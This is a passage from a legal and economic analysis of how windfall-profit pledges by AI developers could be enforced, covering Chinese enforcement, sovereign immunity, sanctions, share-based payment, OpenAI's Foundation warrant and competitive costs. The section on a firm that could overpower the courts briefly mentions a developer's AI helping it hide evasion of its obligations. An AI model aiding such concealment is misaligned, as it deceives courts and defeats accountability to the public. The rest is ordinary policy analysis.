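The recipient's best answer is that the developer signed for business reasons. Its directors will have defended the pledge to shareholders on those grounds, and the developer would struggle to deny this credibly later. The contract should record those reasons and give the recipient real duties, such as running programs and publishing accounts. A bare deed that imposes no duties on the recipient is the weakest version for this purpose. Duties that benefit only the public should also leave British tax relief intact.

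Arbitration has drawbacks. Arbitrators generally can't bind affiliates that never agreed to arbitrate, so each affiliate should sign the arbitration clause. Hearings are usually private, which would spare a developer much of the embarrassment of refusing to pay. The contract should therefore require the arbitrators to publish their award.

### Collecting from a Chinese developer

In China, a recipient would find a foreign court judgment much harder to enforce than an arbitral award. Without a treaty, Chinese courts look for reciprocity, meaning that the other country's courts would enforce Chinese judgments. In 2017 a Wuhan court recognized an American commercial judgment on that basis, and Letters Blogatory, a blog on international litigation, suggested that American courts' own openness had encouraged the decision. A Shanghai court recognized an English judgment in 2022. These decisions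 are encouraging, but a recipient can't be sure that another court will follow them for a sum a thousand times larger.

Ratifying the 2005 convention would remove some of this doubt. According to China Justice Observer, one obstacle is that Chinese law has required the court the parties choose to have a substantial connection with their dispute. A pledge by a Shenzhen company to a Swiss foundation has no obvious connection with London. The convention has no such requirement, though a country can let its own courts turn away disputes that have no connection with it.

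A local Chinese court that wants to refuse enforcement of a foreign arbitral award must first get approval from higher courts, up to the Supreme People's Court. This makes it harder for a local judge to protect an important local employer. The Supreme People's Court has rarely approved refusals on public-policy grounds. It did so in the 2008 *Hemofarm* case, where the arbitrators had ruled on matters that a Chinese court had already decided.

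The recipient has only two years to apply to enforce an arbitration award in China. It should also avoid signing through a Chinese subsidiary, because Chinese law generally doesn't allow a purely domestic dispute to go to arbitration abroad. In 2014 a Beijing court refused to enforce a Korean award over a golf course because both parties were Chinese companies, although a foreigner owned one of them.

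Hong Kong is an attractive seat because a 2019 arrangement lets parties to arbitrations there ask mainland Chinese courts to freeze assets before the arbitrators decide. Few other seats offer this, and without it a developer could move its money during the case.

Even a recipient that wins may not be able to get the money out of China. Chinese banks must check the purpose of large payments abroad, and in late 2016 the authorities began reviewing many transfers above $5 million. A firm that earned 2% of gross world product would owe about $230 billion, roughly 7% of China's foreign-exchange reserves. The Supreme People's Court held in 2005, in a case brought by the Japanese company Mitsui, that breaking currency rules does not in itself violate public policy. A court could therefore enforce the award, but the regulator could still hold up the transfer.

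The contract should let the recipient take payment either from the developer's foreign earnings or in yuan inside China. Chinese factories make medicines, solar panels and other goods that poor countries need, so the recipient could spend yuan there and ship the goods abroad. But it would need official permission to operate in China, because foreign charities must register with the police.

Many Chinese developers have a parent company in the Cayman Islands, where the New York Convention also applies. In Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe speculates that they use this structure because of Chinese capital restrictions and foreign investors' distrust of Chinese corporate law. A recipient could seize the Cayman parent's foreign cash and its shares in other companies. But these parents often control their Chinese businesses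 only through contracts, because China restricts foreign ownership of internet companies. If Chinese courts or regulators stopped honoring those contracts, the recipient would be left with a company that has almost no assets.

O'Keefe also warns that what Chinese law permits may not be politically feasible. In 2021, during a government campaign against the power of technology companies, Alibaba and Tencent each promised 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) for "common prosperity" in China. A Chinese firm with a windfall would face far greater pressure of the same kind, and would probably put its own government ahead of a foreign recipient.

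### State-owned developers and immunity

Bridge defines a developer broadly enough to include a government body. If a government or a company it owns signs the pledge, it may claim sovereign immunity, the rule that one country's courts don't ordinarily judge another country's government. Immunity from lawsuits is separate from immunity from seizure of property, so a recipient can win its case and still collect nothing.

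Most major jurisdictions, including China since January 2024, now deny foreign states immunity for commercial dealings. American courts decide whether an act is commercial by its nature, not its purpose. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that Argentina was acting commercially when it issued bonds, even though it wanted to stabilize its currency. A promise to give money away is less clearly commercial, because companies make such promises but not usually in the course of trade. A state-owned signatory should therefore waive immunity from both suit and execution in writing.

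An agreement to arbitrate also helps. In the United States, it removes immunity from a lawsuit to enforce the award. The Supreme Court made such lawsuits easier in June 2025, when it held in Devas v. Antrix that the immunity statute doesn't require a foreign state-owned company to have significant ties to the United States before an American court can hear the case.

The recipient can't normally collect a state-owned company's debt from the government or from other state companies. It also can't normally collect the government's debt from a state-owned company, unless the state controls the company so closely that a court treats the two as one. Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, won a $1.2 billion award against Venezuela in 2016 and persuaded American courts to let it pursue shares owned by the state oil company. In November 2025, nine years after the award, a judge in Delaware approved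 a sale of those shares.

The former shareholders of the oil company Yukos have waited even longer. Arbitrators awarded them $50 billion against Russia in 2014, still the largest award in history. Russia lost its last appeal in the Dutch courts in October 2025, and the shareholders have recovered very little. A windfall payment could be several times that size, so a recipient shouldn't rely on seizing a hostile government's property. It would be safer to ask a state-owned developer to deposit money with a bank in a third country as security.

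### When the home government blocks payment

The developer's home government could forbid it to pay. The United States, for example, might place sanctions on the recipient or countries where it spends money. The developer would then need a license to pay, and might not try hard to get one. The contract should require the developer to apply for a license, put the money in a blocked account that earns interest, and pay as soon as the law allows.

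The contract should also list alternative currencies and banks. In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), sanctions threatened to delay payments in dollars, and the customer offered euros instead. The UK Supreme Court held that the shipowner could refuse the euros because the contract required dollars. A developer could likewise insist on a payment method that it knew sanctions would block.

Governments can also change the rules on enforcement. The *Protecting Americans from Russian Litigation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill, would stop private parties from enforcing certain foreign judgments and awards in American courts (LegiList, 2025). It covers disputes in which complying with American sanctions prevented a party from performing a contract, and it would apply even to pending claims. A hostile legislature could pass a similar law to block the enforcement of windfall payments.

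Parties can protect themselves against some new laws by choosing a foreign governing law. Under a rule dating from *Antony Gibbs v La Société Industrielle* (1890), a foreign country's law can't cancel a debt governed by English law. If Congress abolished an American developer's pledge, an English tribunal could still order payment from assets outside the United States. The place of payment also matters. In *Ralli Brothers* (1920), a shipping charge was payable in Barcelona, and an English court refused to enforce the part that exceeded a Spanish legal cap. The pledge should therefore require payment in a third country.

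When an American developer makes the pledge, Delaware law is better for a recipient that has to prove the value of a lost chance, but Congress can change how that law applies to the pledge. The parties could instead choose English law and write Delaware's method of valuing that chance into the contract.

Contract terms offer less protection against nationalization. If the state takes over the developer's shares, the company still owes the money, but the government now controls its board. If the state takes the models and data centers, foreign courts will usually recognize the seizure of property inside that state's territory. In *Luther v Sagor* (1921), the English Court of Appeal refused to return timber to a private company after the Soviet government had seized it in Russia. After such a seizure, the recipient could collect only from assets the developer still owned abroad. It might also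 seek compensation under an investment treaty, but arbitrators often require an investor to have put money or other resources at risk, which a body that merely accepted a promise has not done.

O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a government could seize the money after the recipient has it. They suggest setting up several trusts in different countries, with a way to cut off any trust that falls under a government's control. The host countries should respect contracts, be able to defend themselves and be unlikely to act together. This would protect money already paid but would not help to collect what the developer still owes.

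### A firm that could overpower the courts

A developer that owed windfall payments would be among the most powerful organizations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that it could defeat every legal challenge, find unforeseen loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe calls this a very serious objection and adds that the firm's AI might help it hide its evasion. He also points out that people win lawsuits against the American government and very large companies.

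If a firm owes $230 billion, each percentage point added to its chance of winning is worth $2.3 billion, so it could rationally spend more on the case than the recipient will ever have. In ordinary litigation, extra money soon stops helping because there are only so many good lawyers, witnesses and documents. But it may keep helping if the firm can buy influence or has far better AI. Misconduct has already occurred in a case over a much smaller sum. A company called P&ID won an award of $11 billion, including interest, against Nigeria, but an English judge threw it out in 2023 after finding that P&ID had bribed a Nigerian official and used Nigeria's confidential legal documents.

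O'Keefe and colleagues suggest five safeguards. The parties could choose courts and laws with a wide reach, and they could choose courts in countries that reliably enforce court decisions. The recipient could own part of the developer. The developer could pay the recipient's legal fees, and it could give the recipient any AI system that would otherwise give the developer an advantage in court.

The promise to pay legal fees would be the easiest to write into a contract. It should cover costs as they arise, because a recipient with no income couldn't wait five years for reimbursement. Access to the developer's AI is a good idea, but the recipient would be relying on a system that its opponent had built and might still control. A budget to use a rival developer's best system would be safer, provided that system was comparable.

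All five safeguards assume that a court can still make the developer obey. O'Keefe acknowledges that a firm with sufficiently powerful AI might act "as a thug". The clause can't prevent that, but it can reduce the amount that the recipient would need a court to recover. If the money the developer sets aside each quarter goes to an independent custodian in another country, the developer would have to sue to get it back, and the recipient would need a court's help only for the latest quarter and any dispute about the total.

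### Who would sue, and with what money

A single recipient with a direct contract right is the simplest claimant in any country. It should be a company or foundation, because courts everywhere are used to treating these as legal persons. A trust usually has to sue through its trustees, and some civil-law countries have no equivalent of a trust. If every living person held a claim, courts in many countries would have no procedure for combining the claims.

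But a single recipient can be bribed, intimidated or too friendly with the developer to sue. To keep the recipient honest, O'Keefe and colleagues borrow an idea from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, who proposed giving an outside "contract plaintiff" the right to monitor a charity and sue its managers. The pledge could extend this idea by naming two or three organizations in different countries that may sue the developer if the recipient does nothing for six months. English law has let contracts give outsiders such rights since 1999. Any money the organizations win, apart from their costs, should go to the charitable purpose.

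In the Yukos arbitration, for example, the arbitrators ordered Russia to pay $60 million toward the shareholders' legal fees, which didn't cover the decade of appeals that followed. A recipient could afford this if the developer had already spent a year or two in the 1% band, where a firm with Alphabet's 2025 profit would owe $405 million a year. If the windfall came before any such payments, the recipient would depend on the developer's promise to pay the recipient's fees, or on investors who fund lawsuits for a share of the proceeds. Those investors might want a large share, which would leave less for the people the pledge is meant to help.

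### What a treaty would add

A windfall clause is valid without a treaty, but a treaty could commit member states to enforce windfall awards whether or not the pledge counts as commercial under their law, to let the money leave the country, and not to pass laws that cancel the debt. It could also let any member bring a claim against a government that breaks these commitments, so that poor countries could act even if the recipient did not.

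The World Bank's 1965 convention on investment disputes offers a model for a windfall treaty. Its members, which include the United States, Britain and China, must enforce payment of an award as they would a final judgment of their own courts, and cannot refuse on public-policy grounds. The convention does not remove the immunity that protects state assets from seizure, so a windfall treaty would need to lift that immunity for state-owned developers.

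Governments have been slow to accept much less demanding obligations. The 2019 Hague convention took four years to come into force, and the United States has not ratified the 2005 convention almost eighteen years after signing it. Smaller states continue to join, most recently Kosovo, which ratified both on November 30, 2026, according to HCCH's *Kosovo ratifies the 2005 Choice of Court and 2019 Judgments Conventions* (2026). A windfall treaty would matter most in the United States and China, where the leading developers are, and those two governments would have the most money to lose by joining. A treaty among other countries could still help the recipient collect from a developer's foreign subsidiaries, data centers and bank accounts, which would be substantial for a developer that sells worldwide.

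## Paying in shares instead of cash

A recipient that is owed cash has to find it, often in another country, and the developer may already have spent it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the developer could owe shares instead. If the developer's profit or stock-market value passed a set level, it would issue a certain number of new shares to a nonprofit, which it can do even when it has no cash.

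Issuing new shares costs the company nothing, but it reduces the value of everyone else's shares, an effect called dilution. Suppose a company is worth $10 trillion and has 1 billion shares, each worth $10,000. It gives the recipient about 111 million new shares. The company is still worth $10 trillion, but each share is now worth $9,000. The recipient owns 10% of the company, worth $1 trillion, and the existing owners have lost that amount. To give away a fraction *f* of itself, a company must issue *f* ÷ (1 − *f*) new shares for each existing one.

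### Warrants and convertible bonds

The developer could grant the recipient a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If that price is one cent, the warrant is practically a gift of the shares. If it is ten times today's share price, the warrant pays off only if the share price rises more than tenfold.

O'Keefe and colleagues also propose contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares when a stated event occurs. Banks have sold such bonds since the 2008 financial crisis, but bank bonds convert when the bank is in trouble, whereas a windfall bond would convert when the company did extraordinarily well. A warrant is simpler, because a bond also needs terms on interest and repayment in case no windfall arrives.

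A trigger based on the share price can cause problems because the price depends on whether investors expect a handover. Suppose the company in the example must hand over the 10% stake once its shares trade above $10,000, and its business is now worth $10.5 trillion. If investors expect no handover, they will pay $10,500 a share, which triggers it. If they expect a handover, they will pay only $9,450, and it won't happen. No price is then consistent with both the contract and investors' expectations. The contract can avoid this by starting the recipient's stake at zero and increasing it gradually as the price rises, as a warrant with a high purchase price does.

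### What shares make easier

A recipient that already owns shares gains and loses along with the other owners. A company could defeat a cash clause by spinning off its AI unit or swapping it for shares in another firm, but a recipient with shares would get its portion of whatever the other shareholders get. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the company's managers would owe the recipient the same duties they owe other shareholders.

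The recipient also no longer needs to calculate the firm's profit itself every year. If profit is the trigger, the two sides have to agree on the figure only until the shares change hands. But the stake has to be larger than the cash percentage, because shareholders are paid from after-tax profit. For example, the firm that earns 2% of GWP owes $230 billion a year in cash. If it paid 21% tax and distributed the rest, the recipient would need about 13% of the shares to receive the same amount.

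Courts may be more willing to order delivery of shares than payment of a disputed sum. *England & Wales & Windfalls* sees this as a significant advantage, since English judges order specific performance mainly when money can't buy a substitute. In *Cud v Rutter* (1720), a judge refused to order delivery of South Sea Company stock because the buyer could get the same stock elsewhere. In *Duncuft v Albrecht* (1841), another judge ordered a sale of railway shares, which were not always available. A listed developer should therefore promise a special class of shares that nobody can buy on the market. These could convert into ordinary shares when the recipient sells them, to keep them easy to sell.

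A claim to shares also changes which court the recipient should choose. An American court is a poor main forum for a cash claim. But Delaware law treats shares in a Delaware company as property located in Delaware, so a Delaware judge can order the company to issue them without any foreign court's help. The recipient then depends on the developer's home country, however, and can't collect its shares elsewhere if that government turns hostile.

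### Votes and formalities

*England & Wales & Windfalls* explains that, by default, an English company's shareholders must approve a new share issue by a simple majority. They must also give up their right to buy the new shares first, which requires 75% of the vote. Creating a new class of shares requires the same majority. Google DeepMind would have no difficulty getting these approvals because Alphabet owns all of it. However, the recipient should want shares in Alphabet instead, since a parent that sets its subsidiary's prices can control the value of the subsidiary's shares.

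Delaware directors can issue shares that the company's charter already authorizes. If the charter doesn't authorize enough, or lacks the right class, shareholders have to vote to amend it. In *STAAR Surgical v. Waggoner* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that shares were void because the company had never properly adopted the document creating them. Delaware has since made mistakes like this easier to repair, but a developer should still authorize and reserve the shares on the day it signs. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends approaching founders early, while they still own most of the company and can change its rules themselves.

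Listed companies must also follow their stock exchange's rules. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq generally require a shareholder vote before a company issues discounted new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing shares. A company could therefore give away new shares making up almost a sixth of the enlarged total without a vote. A company promising more than that needs to get shareholders' approval when it makes the promise, because they are unlikely to approve it once a windfall is in sight.

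The contract could require cash if the shares prove impossible to issue. *England & Wales & Windfalls* suggests this fallback but warns that a judge might then see money as an adequate substitute for the shares, which would make specific performance less likely.

### Losing value before and after the trigger

Until the trigger, a warrant holder isn't a shareholder, and Delaware directors owe the holder only what the contract requires. In *Lohnes v. Level 3* (2001), a landlord held a warrant to buy shares in a company that then doubled its number of shares through a stock split, roughly halving the price of each. The warrant provided for adjustments after a "capital reorganization" or "reclassification of stock", but a federal appeals court held that neither term covered the split, so the landlord could buy only the original number of shares. A windfall warrant needs adjustments for splits,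 large dividends, spin-offs and mergers, or a developer could make it worthless years before the trigger.

A recipient that already has its stake can also lose money if the company later sells new shares below a fair price. Suppose the recipient owns 10% of a company worth $10 trillion, and the company increases its number of shares by a quarter. The recipient now owns 8%. If the company sold the new shares at full price, it is worth $12.5 trillion, and the stake is still worth $1 trillion. If it sold them to insiders at half price, it is worth $11.25 trillion, and the stake is worth only $900 billion. The recipient should have the right to buy its portion of any new issue, or to receive free shares when the company sells below a fair price.

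A controlling founder can also take value out through enormous pay or cheap sales to another company he owns. Shareholders can sue over this, but in 2025 Delaware made it easier for controllers to protect most such deals from lawsuits by getting approval from independent directors or the other shareholders.

O'Keefe and colleagues want the recipient's shares to be non-voting, partly because of Delaware's takeover law. If conversion gave the recipient control, the directors might have to seek the best available price for that control, as they would when selling the company. Non-voting shares avoid this, but their holder can't remove directors or demand a dividend. So the recipient could own $1 trillion of shares and have little cash to spend. It could sell some, but selling hundreds of billions of dollars' worth would take years and might push down the price.

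### Whether new investors escape the cost

A signatory may struggle to raise money if investors expect to lose part of any windfall. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues propose paying the recipient in shares and letting the firm sell new preferred shares, which would have a claim on windfall profits ahead of the recipient's. They concede that creating these share classes could require a charter amendment.

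Suppose a developer worth $900 billion raises another $100 billion, and half of the resulting $1 trillion valuation reflects the chance of a windfall. If the windfall comes, the recipient gets 10% of the company, or 10% of what remains after preferred shareholders take their share.

| | Existing owners | New investors | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | $900 billion | $100 billion | nothing |
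| Clause, new investors buy ordinary shares | $850 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| Clause, new investors are paid first | $855 billion | $100 billion | $45 billion |

The new investors get $100 billion of value in every row. If they expect dilution, they ask for about 10.5% of the company instead of 10%. The existing owners bear nearly all of the cost whichever kind of share the company sells, and the preferred shares move only $5 billion of it to the recipient. The proposal therefore does very little to make signing cheaper for the people who decide whether to sign.

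Paying in shares does help with a narrower problem, which is that a windfall clause can discourage profitable investments. Suppose a $100 billion investment would add $105 billion to the company's value, all of it in the windfall case. If the recipient held 10% of the company in ordinary shares, it would take $10.5 billion of the gain, leaving $94.5 billion for the people who paid $100 billion, so the company wouldn't invest. If the new investors are paid first, they get their $100 billion back, the existing owners gain $4.5 billion and the recipient gains $0.5 billion. A cash clause can't easily achieve this, because the payment is a percentage of profit, taken before the company pays any shareholder.

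The contract must limit who can buy the preferred shares and at what price. Otherwise founders could sell themselves a prior claim on the whole windfall for very little.

### The OpenAI Foundation's shares and warrant

OpenAI's recapitalization of October 2025 is the closest real example. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation held shares worth $130 billion, or 26% of the business, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, around October 2040.

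In return, the nonprofit gave up its right to profits above the old caps on investors' returns. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held most of the company's profit interests. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his view that a fair deal would have left it with more than half of the shares. Whether the nonprofit got a fair price therefore depends partly on the value of the warrant.

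The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the deal. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists eight commitments that OpenAI made in return for the Delaware attorney general not objecting. The Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Foundation committee can stop the release of a model. The Foundation also gets access to the company's research and models, and the Delaware attorney general gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

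None of the eight commitments fixes the size of the Foundation's stake or the terms of its warrant, though the Delaware office hired its own financial adviser, Moelis, to analyze the deal. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) provides that the Foundation keeps control as long as it holds a special class of shares called Class N. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions across the two states' agreements.

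The Foundation's wealth is still mostly on paper. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* mentions a round of grants worth $40.5 million, about 0.03% of the stake's original value. A stock-market listing would make the shares easier to sell. Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed a confidential draft prospectus in June. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the listing has since slipped to 2027 and that the company is seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Raising the full amount would by itself reduce a 26% stake to about 25.6%.

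### What the warrant might pay

OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant covers, the exact price, or how the warrant would adjust for a split, merger or spin-off. Not For Private Gain calls it a "warrant of unspecified value". *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the company's charter authorizes 17.87 billion common shares and 5.52 billion preferred shares, but these are upper limits and don't show how many the Foundation could receive.

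OpenAI says that the Foundation gets more equity the further the share price is above the warrant's set price at the end of the 15 years. The table assumes that the Foundation can buy shares equal to 10% of those outstanding, at ten times the October 2025 price. The 10% is only illustrative. The table also assumes that the Foundation pays no cash and receives its gain in new shares, and that the company issues no other shares.

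| Rise in share price | Growth per year | Value of OpenAI | Extra stake | Value of extra stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 16.6% | $5 trillion | none | nothing |
| 12 times | 18.0% | $6 trillion | 1.6% | $98 billion |
| 20 times | 22.1% | $10 trillion | 4.8% | $476 billion |
| 50 times | 29.8% | $25 trillion | 7.4% | $1.85 trillion |

If the warrant covered only 1% of the shares, the payment at 20 times would be about $50 billion. The company's description, "significant additional equity", could fit either figure.

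The trigger is also further away than the company's valuation suggests. Bret Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* refers to a valuation milestone, but the published condition concerns the share price. Selling new shares for $100 billion adds $100 billion to the company's valuation without raising the share price. A valuation of $1.25 trillion would be two and a half times the original $500 billion, but the share price would have risen by a smaller multiple if part of the increase came from new investors' money.

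A public prospectus would probably settle most of these questions, because American companies have to disclose important rights to acquire their shares. The chipmaker AMD, which is a listed company, published the contract when it gave OpenAI a warrant in October 2025. AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025) entitles OpenAI, subject to conditions, to buy up to 160 million shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total.

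### How OpenAI's arrangement compares with a windfall clause

The warrant can start paying long before a windfall clause would require substantial payments. If investors value OpenAI at 25 times its after-tax profit, then at a valuation of $5 trillion it would earn about $253 billion a year before tax, or 0.21% of 2025 GWP. It would owe only about $1.3 billion a year under the windfall function. It would enter the 20% band at a valuation of about $23 trillion, 47 times its October 2025 valuation.

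But the warrant depends on the share price at a single date. If OpenAI's shares rose fiftyfold by 2032 and fell to five times their original price by 2040, the warrant would apparently pay nothing. Under a windfall clause, OpenAI would have paid in each good year. If the windfall came in 2045, the Foundation would benefit only through the shares it already owned.

The Foundation's control of the company also makes the warrant harder to enforce. At the recapitalization, every Foundation director except one also sat on OpenAI Group's board, though OpenAI promised that a second director would leave that board within a year. If OpenAI Group refused to honor the warrant, or moved value out of the company before 2040, the Foundation directors deciding whether to sue would mostly be directors of OpenAI Group too.

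The Foundation's shares are in the main company, so they also reflect the profits of its foreign subsidiaries. The Foundation is less certain to spend money abroad. Its mission is to benefit all of humanity, but none of the published commitments requires it to spend a set portion outside the United States.

The attorneys general provide a check that an ordinary windfall clause lacks. The Delaware Department of Justice says that under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". She could act if the Foundation's directors failed to protect its warrant. But only Delaware's voters elect her, and a person in Kenya or Bangladesh who thought she had been too lenient would have no obvious way to challenge her decision.

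## Whether signing puts a firm at a disadvantage

A developer that pledges part of a future windfall has less to offer its investors. O'Keefe and colleagues take this objection seriously, because if only conscientious firms sign, the clause could help their less conscientious rivals win. They accept that a clause with unavoidable perverse incentives may not be worth pursuing. The objection has four steps:

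1. Investors expect the pledge to take part of any windfall, so they pay less for a signatory's shares.
2. The signatory therefore raises less money than its rivals, or gives up more of the company to raise the same amount.
3. The developer with the most money takes the lead.
4. Responsible firms therefore either sign and fall behind, or refuse to sign.

### How much less investors would pay

The pledge reduces only the part of a firm's value that comes from windfall outcomes. If *w* is that part and *r* is the average share of profit that the pledge takes in those outcomes, the firm's value falls by *w* × *r*. The table applies this to a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at the price of its November 2026 share offering. The last column shows how much of its equity the company must sell to raise $100 billion.

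| Value from windfall outcomes | Average pledge rate | Fall in value | Loss to shareholders | Stake sold for $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No pledge | none | nothing | 6.3% |
| 40% | 10% | 4% | $60 billion | 6.5% |
| 60% | 30% | 18% | $270 billion | 7.5% |

Under the illustrative windfall function, a firm pledges 10% of its profit when it earns about 1.9% of GWP. The share reaches 30% only when the firm earns about 16% of GWP, or $17.6 trillion a year in a world economy of $110 trillion, so the last row is an extreme case. If a firm pays 21% tax and can't deduct its pledge payments, the 4% fall becomes about 5%.

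A share price alone isn't enough to tell how much of a company's value comes from windfall outcomes. If investors pay 25 times after-tax profit, a company worth $1.5 trillion needs to earn about $76 billion a year before tax, too little for it to owe anything under the clause. But a small chance of a windfall could also account for much of the price. Suppose the company earns 2% of GWP ten years from now. At the same multiple it would then be worth about $43 trillion, or $17 trillion today with a 10% discount rate. A 3.6% chance of that outcome is worth $600 billion, which is 40% of the company's $1.5 trillion value.

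Expected value depends on the size of an outcome as well as its probability, so unlikely windfall profits can still make up a large share of a signatory's expected value. Investors in startups often pay mainly for the small chance of an enormous success. O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2020 that windfall profits made up very little of a signatory's expected value because they were so unlikely, but low probability alone doesn't show that. The first step of the objection is therefore sound, and a loss of several percent is plausible for a leading developer today.

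### Whether dearer capital decides the race

A lower share price makes capital more expensive, but the company can still raise it. In the 4% case, it gets the same $100 billion by selling an extra 0.2% of itself. Its existing owners bear the cost, and its research budget stays the same.

Owners might refuse to sell more shares if they feared losing control, but Anthropic's founders don't face this danger. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company the founders own holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and selling more ordinary shares doesn't reduce that percentage.

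The objection also applies mainly to firms that sell new shares. Lenders have little reason to charge a signatory more, because it deducts interest before calculating its profit and owes substantial payments under the clause only when it is extraordinarily rich. Large technology companies such as Microsoft fund much of their data-center spending from the cash their businesses bring in.

Leadership depends on money, but less closely than the objection assumes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its offering and still had $131 billion, so it had become a leading developer while using up very little of its investors' money. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it will need far more from now on. If it had to cover the difference of about $670 billion between those commitments and the money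 it still had entirely with new shares, it would sell 30.9% of the company without a pledge, 31.8% in the 4% case and 35.3% in the 18% case.

A small funding gap could still matter in a close race. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. When each improvement speeds up the next, a lead of a few months could grow. A developer already struggling to raise money might be right to worry about a pledge that took even 4% of its value.

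O'Keefe and colleagues reply that only winners owe large sums, and a firm that earns more than 1% of GWP has already shown it can compete. This answers the worry that payments would cripple a young firm, but investors could still price in the pledge years earlier. The reply also assumes a single winner. If a signatory and a rival each earned 2% of GWP, the signatory would owe $230 billion a year that its rival could spend on chips and researchers.

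### What a firm gets for signing

Signing also has benefits, which O'Keefe and colleagues expect to outweigh the cost. Their most striking evidence is about recruitment, where they cite a finding that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one.

The figure comes from the Norwegian economists Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang. In a working-paper version of the study (2011), they combined official Norwegian records with reputation data from an employer branding firm. They found that more responsible firms paid workers significantly less, after adjusting for many differences between workers and firms. But some unmeasured feature of the jobs might explain part of this correlation. A comparison of strong and poor reputations is also weak evidence of what one contract could do, because signing a windfall clause would not by itself turn a poor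 reputation into a strong one.

An experiment gives better evidence that social responsibility attracts workers. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, economists varied how a firm advertised its jobs and collected data on more than 1,100 job seekers. Describing the work as socially oriented brought in 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% pay rise would have, and attracted more productive workers. IZA World of Labor's *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?* reviews survey and register data that support the same conclusion. None of this research is about AI researchers choosing between million-dollar offers, or about a promise that may never cost the employer anything.

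Even the full 38% saving on wages might not cover the cost of the pledge. At a 10% discount rate, a loss of $60 billion today is equivalent to losing $6 billion a year forever. To save that much each year, a firm that cut wages by 38% would need an annual payroll of nearly $16 billion. If signing cut wages by a more plausible 5%, the payroll would have to be $120 billion. The main benefit would probably be hiring better people, which matters a great deal when a few hundred researchers can decide which firm leads, but nobody has measured how much a pledge would help.

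The argument that public goodwill would benefit firms that sign rests on studies showing that responsible companies tend to perform better financially. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a "virtuous cycle" in which companies that give earn more and can then give more. But companies may give more simply because they are already profitable, which weakens the evidence that giving raises earnings. The political scientist David Vogel, whom they also cite, thinks responsibility pays only for some firms, chiefly those that build their brand on it or that activists target.

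Leading AI developers probably belong to that group. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) places the fund's announcement in the context of an increasingly negative public reaction to AI. Lise Buyer, an adviser on share offerings, told CNBC that the timing was "beneficial from an image perspective", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Announces 'Public Benefit Fund', Committing 5% of Its Shares* (2026). But the fund isn't a binding pledge, so a company may be able to get much of the goodwill without binding itself.

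A pledge might also lower the risk of punitive taxes or nationalization. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits.

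The company plainly thought that generosity could protect it, but the governor's refusal shows that a gift can also draw attention to the giver's wealth. Some critics feared that signing a windfall clause would likewise draw attention to a firm, by suggesting that it expected to become enormously rich and powerful. That worry has faded, because developers now say such things themselves. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic refers to AI that "exerts tremendous and potentially decisive influence" over human affairs.

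### The end of OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI is the best test of the objection because it once limited what its investors could earn. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm under its nonprofit and capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their stake. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said at the time that it expected to set lower caps for later investors.

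The cap began to loosen before OpenAI dropped it. The Economist reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025. Ten such increases would have raised a cap of 100 times to 619 times.

OpenAI explained why it was abandoning the cap in two public statements. In December 2024 it wrote that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale required "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman said the capped structure had made sense when a single project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". The company removed the cap in its October 2025 reorganization.

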